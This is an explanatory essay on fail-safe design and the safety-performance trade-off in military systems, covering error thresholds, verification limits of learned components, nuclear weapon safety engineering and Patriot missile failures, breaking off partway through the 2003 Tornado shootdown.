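# Fail-safe design and the trade between safety and performance in military AI systems

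## What fail-safe design means and what it costs

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a failure leaves it in a state that does less harm. It does not prevent failures such as snapped cables, power losses or computer crashes, but it lets the designer choose what the machine does after one. Railways and lifts relied on the idea long before computers existed. Armed forces now apply it to warheads, aircraft, drones and targeting software. Some of this equipment contains learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by engineers.

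Safeguards of this kind usually reduce performance. They can shorten a system's range, slow it down, let a target get away or cause an entire mission to fail. A safety-for-performance trade is a decision to give up some of one for more of the other. Much of the argument over military AI is about which of these trades are worth making and whether anyone can check that the safeguard works.

### Where a failed machine ends up

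A fail-safe system is designed to fall back to a particular condition, its safe state, when something goes wrong. With a railway semaphore signal, the signaller has to pull on a cable to hold the arm at "clear". If the cable breaks, the arm returns to "danger" and trains stop. In a lift, the tension of the hoisting cable keeps the brakes off the rails in the shaft, so the brakes come on if the cable snaps. In both machines, a constant pull maintains the dangerous condition, and losing that pull restores the safe state. The drawback is that a broken signal cable holds up every train on the line, including those with empty track ahead.

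The US rules for automatic train control, in part 236, subpart I, of the Code of Federal Regulations, strictly define a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment when the system fails. The Code's *Failsafe* rule for ships is less strict. It requires designers to evaluate the state for each subsystem, system or vessel to find "the least critical consequence", which allows for some harm in every available state. The safe state also depends on the device. A valve on a tank of hazardous fluid should close when it loses power, but an electric gate across the road to a housing estate should open so that fire engines can get through.

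A snapped cable triggers a lift's brake directly, but an electronic safeguard must first detect the failure, so either the detection or the fallback can go wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Assurance Criteria and Processes* requires a train-control product to detect any credible single failure that could cause a hazard, and to reach a known safe state before it falsely activates any physical appliance. The criteria also cover common-mode failure, in which two components that should back each other up fail in the same way.

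Some machines are dangerous to stop. An airliner in flight cannot shut down its flight controls, so designers make them fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure, perhaps less well. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, at the highest of four safety integrity levels, which designers typically reach through redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

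Graceful degradation means losing function in stages instead of all at once. For example, a fly-by-wire airliner that loses some sensors may drop its automatic stall protection while the pilot can still steer. Sometimes the degraded mode only has to last long enough to reach a safe state. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a manual fallback where train control is integrated with a locomotive's electronics, so that the crew can still bring the locomotive to a safe stop after any loss of electronic control.

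### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job when someone tries to use it. A missile that never launches is useless, even though it is safe for everyone near it. A missile can also be reliable but unsafe, for example if it launches every time its firing circuit closes but a stray current can close the circuit.

The National Academies committee defined safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and called a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. By this definition, nothing is absolutely safe. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day would have one fatal accident in about 25,000 years on average. The tolerable level also depends on the setting, and the committee noted that it differs for the same aircraft in military and commercial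 service.

A system can also cause harm without breaking down. The committee pointed to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their capabilities. A target-recognition program can run without a fault and still label a bus as a missile launcher. Spare copies of the program will not help, because they will make the same mistake.

### Two errors and one threshold

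A system that picks out targets can go wrong in two ways. A false engagement is an attack on something that the system should have left alone. A missed engagement is a failure to act against a real threat. Many such systems compute a score for each object, higher for objects that look more like threats, and treat everything above a threshold *t* as a threat. Raising *t* makes false engagements rarer and missed engagements more common. The expected loss per object is:

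L(t) = C_F × (1 − p) × F(t) + C_M × p × M(t)

C_F is the cost of one false engagement and C_M is the cost of one miss, both in the same unit. A share p of the objects are threats, and the remaining 1 − p are harmless. F(t) is the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless objects that score above the threshold t, and M(t) is the miss rate, the fraction of threats that score below it. Each term in the sum is the cost of one kind of error multiplied by how often that error happens.

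The formula has long been used outside the military. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it in 1999 to score software that recognises people by their voices, and kept the same form in its 2016 evaluation plan.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose that 1,000 objects pass in front of a sensor and ten of them are threats.

| Setting | False-positive rate | Miss rate | False engagements | Missed threats |
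|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 5% | 10% | about 50 | 1 |
| High threshold | 0.5% | 40% | about 5 | 4 |
| Better system | 0.5% | 10% | about 5 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from low to high avoids about 45 false engagements but lets three more threats through. If the two errors are equally bad, the high threshold is clearly better. The low one is better only if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false engagement. If an attack begins and one object in ten is a threat, that break-even ratio falls to about 1.4, even with the same machine and the same error rates. A threshold that suits a quiet week can therefore be badly wrong during a raid, and the crew may not know p until afterwards.

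The costs are harder still to set. Organisers of a voice-recognition contest can choose them, and TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* for 2026 sets both costs at 1 and the share of targets at 0.01. In air defence, weighing the cost of shooting down an airliner (C_F) against that of leaving a city undefended (C_M) is a moral and political judgement, and anyone who leaves the factory setting unchanged is still making it. The formula also averages over everything the sensor sees, so a system with a low expected loss may still perform very badly in a rare situation.

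### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Plot the miss rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and the result is a trade curve. A new threshold moves the system to another point on the same curve, where one error is rarer and the other more common. For given costs, and a smooth curve, the best point is where

−dM/dF = C_F(1 − p) / (C_M p)

The left side is how much the miss rate falls when the false-positive rate rises slightly, and the right side is how much it must fall to justify that rise. When the left side is smaller, the additional false engagements do more harm than the reduction in misses prevents.

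A better system has a different curve. The system in the last row of the table has the low threshold's miss rate and the high threshold's false-positive rate, a combination that no adjustment of the original system could achieve. Designers can build such a system with more training data, or with additional sensors such as radar and lidar (ranging by laser) that still perform well when camera recognition fails.

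Safety and performance therefore sometimes conflict and sometimes improve together. A crew in action can use only the equipment it has, so reducing false engagements means accepting more misses. A procurement office with several years and a budget can ask for a system that reduces both. This requires more money, weight or time, and the buyer may then use the whole improvement to increase performance, for example by extending the weapon's range until false engagements are as frequent as before.

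Safeguards also involve trade-offs. The National Academies committee described a detector that checks whether a system is still within its operational domain, the range of conditions it can handle, and stops it from operating elsewhere. Designers have to set the detector to catch essentially every departure without raising too many false alarms, each of which may cause a mission to fail. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the example of automatic emergency braking in a car, which can cause an accident by missing an obstacle or by braking unnecessarily.

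Designers may sometimes want the riskier setting. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US workshops, mostly argues for stronger assurance but allows that some circumstances may call for "calculated and adjustable risks for higher performance".

### What military use adds

War is an obvious case of such circumstances, and it adds an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. Redundancy works because independent parts rarely break at the same moment. But an enemy who finds an input that fools one sensor can use it to fool every identical sensor, deliberately causing the common-mode failure that railway engineers treat as an accident. The enemy can also exploit the safe state. If a drone flies home whenever it loses its radio link, jamming the link is an easy way to get rid of it.

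The National Academies committee reported that researchers have fooled image-recognition systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to manipulated images, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 per cent.

Conditions in the field also differ from those in a component's training or test data, a difference engineers call distribution shift. Even a small change can hurt performance. The National Academies report describes a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions outperformed it easily.

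Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, argue that performance is necessarily lower in real scenarios than in tests, because any data set is a finite sample of the world. "Necessarily" seems a little strong, since a deployment can be easier than the test. But they also ask whether an adversary could deliberately cause the drop in performance, and in that case the system is unlikely to perform better than it did in the test.

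Data are also scarce. A carmaker can log millions of ordinary journeys, but no army has recorded millions of missile attacks, and it may lack pictures of equipment that an opponent has kept hidden. Simulation fills part of the gap but adds a further mismatch between the simulator and the real world.

Holding fire can also get people killed. A train is usually safe once it stops, but an air-defence battery that shuts down while a missile is incoming leaves the people in the missile's path without its protection. The battery then has no safe state in the railway regulators' sense. Its designers have to weigh the risk of firing wrongly against the risk of failing to fire when needed, or make the battery fail-operational, so that it keeps working after a fault.

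Rueß and Burton write that traditional safety engineering assumes a system can fall back on a responsible human operator, but that an emergency brake has to act faster than any human can. Kroll and Berzins warn that even when there is time, human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. Supervisors tire of alarms, misread which mode the machine is in and lose skills they no longer practise. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

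### Why learned components strain the usual method

Before trusting a safeguard, engineers check that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. This check is called verification. Validation is the separate question of whether the specification is the right one.

For an emergency brake, Rueß and Burton write S for the set of road situations known to be safe and EB for the braking manoeuvre. The brake is safe in their sense if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any situation in S leads to another situation in S. Verification proves this statement, and validation checks whether S is the right set. Even with a correct proof, the car can be unsafe if the designers forgot about a lorry close behind on an icy road when they defined S.

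Safety engineers usually organise this work in the shape of a V. They write the requirements and divide them among the components on the way down, build the components at the bottom, and test each part against its requirements on the way up. The method assumes that every component has a written specification, but a learned component has only a set of training examples as its specification, as the National Academies committee put it. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

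Kroll and Berzins describe the difference between conventional software and machine learning as one between deduction and induction. In conventional software, engineers state how the program should behave and then check that it does. In machine learning, they choose a data set and a training objective, and the behaviour follows from those. No line of code contains the rule for "tank", so a reviewer cannot check that rule by reading the code. This complicates the US military's safety analysis under its standard MIL-STD-882E. Researchers have used formal verification, a mathematical proof covering every input in a stated range, on some neural networks. But the National Academies committee found that methods for proving resistance to manipulated inputs do not scale to large networks, and that it is unclear how to specify the presence of a car in an image. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly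 on testing.

Testing can miss flaws in what a classifier has learned. The committee mentions a classifier for bears and dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program can score well on test pictures from the same collection. A related weakness is that training teaches a network little beyond the features that separate the classes in its data. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones only in other features, the network will classify it as one of them, possibly with a very high score.

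A wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.99 will pass almost any threshold at which the system remains useful. The committee therefore wants learned components to report calibrated uncertainty, so that claims made with probability 0.99 are true 99 per cent of the time. If the probabilities are calibrated, the system minimises expected loss by engaging only when the probability of a threat exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M), where C_F is the loss from a false engagement and C_M is the loss from a miss. If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 0.9, but this cut-off gives no protection when the probabilities are wrong.

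To show how far learned components fall short, the National Academies committee compared the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading vision program on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Taken literally, the program's error rate is thirty million times the baseline. The comparison is rough. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts errors per photograph, while the committee gave no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which safety engineers often count per hour of operation. A newer program would not change the conclusion much, since even 99.9 per cent accuracy would leave an error rate a million times the baseline.

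The committee did not expect statistical learning alone to close this gap, so engineers would have to make the whole system safer than its learned parts. They can add different sensors, or use run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller when a safety limit is near. They can also let a component abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is too low.

The National Academies committee favoured developing systems from a catalogue of scenarios that covers the whole operational domain. The designers set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, so that a good overall average cannot hide poor performance in a rare but dangerous case. The targets are strictest where errors do the most harm, and the designers collect training data to meet them. A separate team then gathers its own data and tests the result.

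Each learned component should have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the component's training data. Testers can only try the detector on novel inputs they already have, so they must assume that these resemble the ones it will meet in use. The committee concluded that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The problem is harder when an opponent can choose the inputs.

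The National Academies study covers civil systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and reflects knowledge at the end of 2024. It excludes security and the role of the human operator, both of which are central to military use. The study is therefore better evidence that the problem is difficult than that the remedies are adequate. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy institute, reached a similar judgement about newer models in March of that year, when it argued that higher benchmark scores had not brought matching gains in real-world reliability. However, it relied on the National Academies study, which limits its value as independent confirmation.

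## Nuclear weapons: always work when ordered, never otherwise

In the late 1950s the US Air Force developed a procedure called "Fail Safe" for the nuclear bombers of its Strategic Air Command (SAC). On warning of a Soviet attack, the bombers would take off before anyone had confirmed that the warning was real. Each crew would fly towards its target as far as a set point, then return home unless it had received a "go" word. The Air Force chief of staff described the procedure in 1958 in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, and told the Joint Chiefs that he had already ordered SAC to launch its alert force this way in a defence emergency.

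According to Time's report from the period, *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turning point varied with every mission. A crew ordered to continue still had to check the order with base and complete several cross-checks. The procedure later became commonly known as "positive control".

A radio message may fail to arrive because a receiver breaks, the enemy jams the frequency or headquarters has been destroyed. The crew cannot tell any of these from a decision not to attack, so planners had to decide in advance what crews should do if they heard nothing. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. Suppose a recall order would get through equally often, and 100 bombers take off on a false alarm. If crews attacked unless recalled, about five would miss the recall and bomb the Soviet Union. Under SAC's rule, all 100 would turn back, but in a real war about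 five crews in 100 would also turn back despite an order to attack.

The rule also let SAC react faster. The chief of staff expected future warning radars to pick up false targets. Bombers could be recalled and missiles could not, so SAC could launch bombers on a warning too doubtful to justify firing missiles. He claimed SAC could do this without "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, but armed bombers can crash. According to the National Security Archive, SAC tested an airborne alert from September to December 1958 that kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air from a base in Maine. Positive control governed their orders, but it could not prevent a bomb from detonating in a burning aircraft.

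### Always and never

The weapon therefore needed its own safeguards. A nuclear weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use, and never go off otherwise. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes this requirement, which engineers call the always/never problem. Weaver wrote the paper in 2014 as an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories.

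Early weapons had removable nuclear cores, which crews kept separate until shortly before use so that a crash on the way could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material permanently in place. These could be readied faster, but only switches and similar devices kept electrical energy away from the explosive. When Sandia's engineers pressed for an additional safety device on missile warheads, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability.

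A simple model shows what the Army stood to lose. Suppose that a warhead has n independent switches in series. Each closes by accident with probability p and fails to close on command with probability r. Then

P(accidental arming) = pⁿ

P(dud) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ nr

Suppose each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to close when ordered. Adding a second switch cuts the chance of accidental arming from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and raises the share of duds from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. The Army was right that every switch reduces reliability, but each one adds only about 1 dud per 1,000 weapons while dividing the chance of accidental arming by 1,000.

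Officials also had to decide how small the risk should be. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, so it recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s it was unclear whether such limits applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic energy, settled the question in 1968 with criteria that were still essentially in force when Weaver wrote.

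| Situation | Maximum probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion | weapon lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions | 1 in a million | accident or exposure |
| High explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in a million | such detonation |

The first two limits concern a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its first arming signal. The third, called one-point safety, requires that the nuclear yield not exceed the equivalent of four pounds of TNT if the high explosive around the nuclear material is set off at a single point, as it probably would be in a crash or fire. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces Walske's further condition that one-point safety must come from the nuclear design itself, without a separate safing device.

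The limit for accidents applies once an accident has happened, so careful flying does not help designers meet it. It also covers only the "never" half of always/never, since a weapon that has been through a fire is not expected to work but must still be safe.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two nuclear bombs on board. One bomb fell free and broke apart on impact. The other came down under its parachute with little damage.

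Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, but he was also critical of the switch. Switches of this kind often ran on a 28-volt supply from the aircraft, and shorted wires or human error had moved one to the armed position on several other flights.

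The bomb's designers had intended the four mechanisms to back each other up, but a single event defeated three of them. Some safety devices of that time were sensors that responded to acceleration or air pressure. A bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so these sensors could not distinguish the two.

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counted 32 US accidents in which a weapon's explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped. None caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but 32 accidents are too few to show that the risk is very low. If every accident carried the same probability q of a nuclear detonation, the chance of 32 accidents without one would be (1 − q)³², which is above 5 per cent for q up to about 9 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore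 cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 12 per accident. Showing by the same method that the risk is below 1 in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation.

Sandia's safety engineers also concluded that the record of past accidents proved little about safety, because there had been too few of them and future ones could differ in too many ways. They began to test components in fires and other abnormal conditions. Circuit boards melted and shorted, wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and impacts or stray signals forced switches closed. Donnell notes that some short circuits led to further, more dangerous faults, although earlier designers had assumed that a short circuit to ground would simply make the weapon a dud. The engineers displayed the wreckage in a "burned board room" to persuade their managers and visiting officials.

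### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's answer, which it developed in 1972, was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). It rests on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts essential for a detonation. Barriers enclose these parts in an "exclusion region". The weapon must also work when ordered, so arming signals need a way in, which a switch called a strong link controls. A strong link is built to withstand an accident, and if it does break, it stays in the safe position.

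Incompatibility means that arming requires a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. A loose wire can supply 28 volts, so a strong link requires a specific complex pattern, called the unique signal. The weapon does not contain this pattern until a crew deliberately arms it, and a wrong pattern locks the link permanently in the safe state. The signal is evidence of human intent, which no height or acceleration sensor can provide. In the ENDS design that the Drell panel described, a second strong link responds to conditions of the intended flight, such as its trajectory, and the weapon cannot arm until both links have closed.

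Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, designed to fail permanently under less stress than the strong links and barriers can take. In a fuel fire, for example, the sequence is:

1. The fire heats the whole weapon, while the barriers and strong links still keep stray electricity out.
2. The weak link reaches its failure temperature, and the weapon can no longer detonate as designed.
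3. The strong links may fail as the temperature rises further, but stray electricity now reaches a weapon that cannot use it.

The argument depends only on the weak link always failing first, so designers do not have to predict how a fire will start or how long it will last.

A fourth principle, independence, allows two strong links to meet Walske's limit of 1 in a million. The Drell panel reported that tests and detailed analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail less than 1 time in 1,000. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. But if just one in 100 of a link's failures has a cause that defeats both links, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the limit. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complicated.

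The panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, but the armed forces and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for refitting old weapons. In 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS.

### The Navy's choice of explosive

ENDS protects against an unintended arming signal, but a violent accident can set off a warhead's high explosive directly, which would scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. The panel estimated that one such detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind and that the cleanup would cost at least half a billion dollars.

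Insensitive high explosive greatly reduces this danger. According to the panel's report to the House Armed Services Committee, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, whereas the insensitive kind requires 1,200 to 1,300. But insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it is heavier and bulkier for its yield.

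In 1983 US planners chose conventional explosive over insensitive explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept slightly less powerful warheads, perhaps 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. A shorter range would have meant fewer targets within reach or a smaller area of sea for the submarines to operate in. The planners also judged the safety benefit of insensitive explosive to be close to insignificant, because the Navy handles its missiles at isolated bases and then takes them to sea.

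Seven years later the Drell panel questioned this judgement. To save space, the Trident II carries its warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose high-energy propellant can detonate. The panel feared that an accident during loading could set off the motor and that fragments would then set off the explosive in the warheads, which could scatter plutonium or possibly produce a nuclear yield. A safer propellant in the third stage would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

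The panel found that the data for a credible safety analysis of the W88 were missing, but it did not declare the warhead unsafe. It wanted the burden of proof to lie with those who said a weapon was safe, and it called for a prompt review of whether to redesign the missile while warhead production was at a standstill. It also pointed out that if arms-control treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a Trident II with the safer explosive and propellant could fly even further than the existing one. The loss of performance in 1983 followed from the requirement to carry eight warheads to maximum range, which a government can change.

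Dick Cheney, then the secretary of defense, had already defended the W88 that May. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted him as calling it safe "when properly and safely deployed", a condition that made safety depend partly on how crews handled the weapon. The panel noted that the Navy could remove the loading hazard by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube.

The redesign never happened. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements and new handling procedures had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. It added that Drell himself no longer thought changes to the nuclear components were worth the drawbacks for reliability, arms control and nonproliferation. When the US refurbished the W88, it replaced the ageing conventional explosive with new conventional explosive, completing the first such warhead in July 2021,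 according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA (2023)). Experts who spoke to Physics Today expect a planned successor, the W93, to use insensitive explosive.

### When silence means fire

Under positive control, a crew that hears nothing stops, whereas in a fail-deadly arrangement silence is a reason to attack. This is meant to deter an enemy who might hope to escape retaliation by killing the other side's leaders before they can give an order, because the force would retaliate without them.

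The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. In most published accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The accounts rely heavily on the recollections of former Soviet officers and designers, and differ on how much of this was automatic.

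A communications failure would therefore have kept one SAC bomber from attacking, but in Perimeter it would have met one of the conditions for a launch. The safety of a system like Perimeter depends on its other launch conditions not being met at that moment, and on the crew being free to refuse.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports. Under section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the use of AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human in the loop. Two of the lawmakers behind that section, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Donald Trump in September 2026 to obtain the same commitment from Xi, according to the National Herald's *US lawmakers want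 Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than the 2024 principle, but Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was more general. Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

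Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see from outside whether an officer or a program is making a decision. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy. He also wants an explicit ban on AI that decides independently to use nuclear weapons. There may be some support for such rules. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

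Even a pledge that both sides kept would protect only the last step. If a learned component in a warning system reports an attack that is not happening, a president may believe it and give a valid order. The crew would then send the correct unique signal, and every strong link would close as designed.

### What carries over to learned components

Some critics of military AI, including Khlaaf and West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, treat nuclear-age risk thresholds as a model. It is much harder to show that a neural network meets a threshold such as 1 in a million than to write that figure into its requirements.

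Nuclear engineers support their risk figure of 1 in a million by working out how each of a few parts can fail and combining the results. Donnell writes that nobody can "test in" safety, because destructive tests are very expensive and no number of them could cover every possible accident. Designers rely instead on properties such as melting temperature and electrical conductivity, and keep the number of safety-critical features small. Even then, the Drell panel thought it physically impossible to confirm the figure for all contingencies. It is a well-supported engineering judgement, and nobody has measured the risk directly.

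A neural network offers no such starting point. It may contain millions of fitted numbers, none of which has an individual failure rate that an engineer could look up or combine with the others. Engineers would have to test the network as a whole, which, by the arithmetic used for the 32 accidents, would take about three million independent trials without an error.

The weak link does not carry over well either. Its nearest equivalent is the novelty detector, which would have to shut a classifier down before its answers became unreliable, just as the weak link must fail before the strong link. Metallurgists can confirm the order of failure by measuring two melting points, but nobody has a comparable measurement to guarantee that the detector would act in time on every unfamiliar input.

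The principle of independence still applies, but networks with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so engineers cannot simply multiply their error rates. A network and a physical interlock have much less in common. If a weapon can fire only after a person has sent a coded signal through a strong link, that safeguard does not depend on what the network computes. The interlock stops the weapon from firing without an order, but it does not stop a person from giving the order because the network has misidentified a target.

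The default to inaction carries over most easily, since a designer can make any weapon, with or without a learned component, hold fire until a valid signal arrives. The drawback is an occasional failure to act on a real order, which SAC could accept because the other 95 bombers in 100 would still have gone on to their targets.

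## The Patriot missile battery: when both firing and holding fire can kill

A battery defending a base against missiles may get only one chance to act, unlike a fleet of bombers. The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, which entered service in 1984, has caused deaths both by holding fire and by firing. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

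### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew, eight launchers and communications equipment, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Six batteries usually form a battalion, whose headquarters coordinates them. The radar sends out pulses, and the battery's computer combines the echoes into a track that gives an object's height, speed and direction. The computer then compares the track with stored criteria to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded radio query and friendly aircraft reply automatically.

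If a Patriot crew does nothing, the operating mode determines whether the battery fires. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The crew can still abort an interceptor in flight.

Patriot's developers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and classification errors are more likely, so the Army originally instructed crews not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. In 1992, Hawley warned the Army that it was relying too heavily on automatic mode, which gives operators few chances to influence an engagement, but he "got nowhere".

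### Dhahran: a clock error and a missed missile

Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place for days and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and searches only a small region around that point, the range gate. If an object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and continues the engagement. The prediction needs an accurate time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). After 100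 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this would shift the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the gate. But Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the slow clock does not fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. Programmers adapting Patriot to faster targets had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not everywhere the program needed it. Because of this partial upgrade, the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate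 one, so the old rounding error no longer cancelled out and the whole 0.34 seconds remained.

The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the failure at Dhahran, when Israeli data on 11 February showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The data came from Israeli batteries because US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their own, fearing that the recorders might shut them down. Army officials assumed that nobody else ran a battery for as long as the Israelis did. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran that had been running for over 100 hours failed to engage an incoming Scud. The new software arrived there the next day.

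Turning the battery off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. GAO mentions no alarm for the drift, so the crew probably had no reason to restart the battery. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long dispute over how well Patriot performed in that war.

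### The Tornado: eight contributory factors

In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. On the night of 22 March an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors.

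One factor was the computer's classification criteria. They were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have limited them to the known threat from Iraq.

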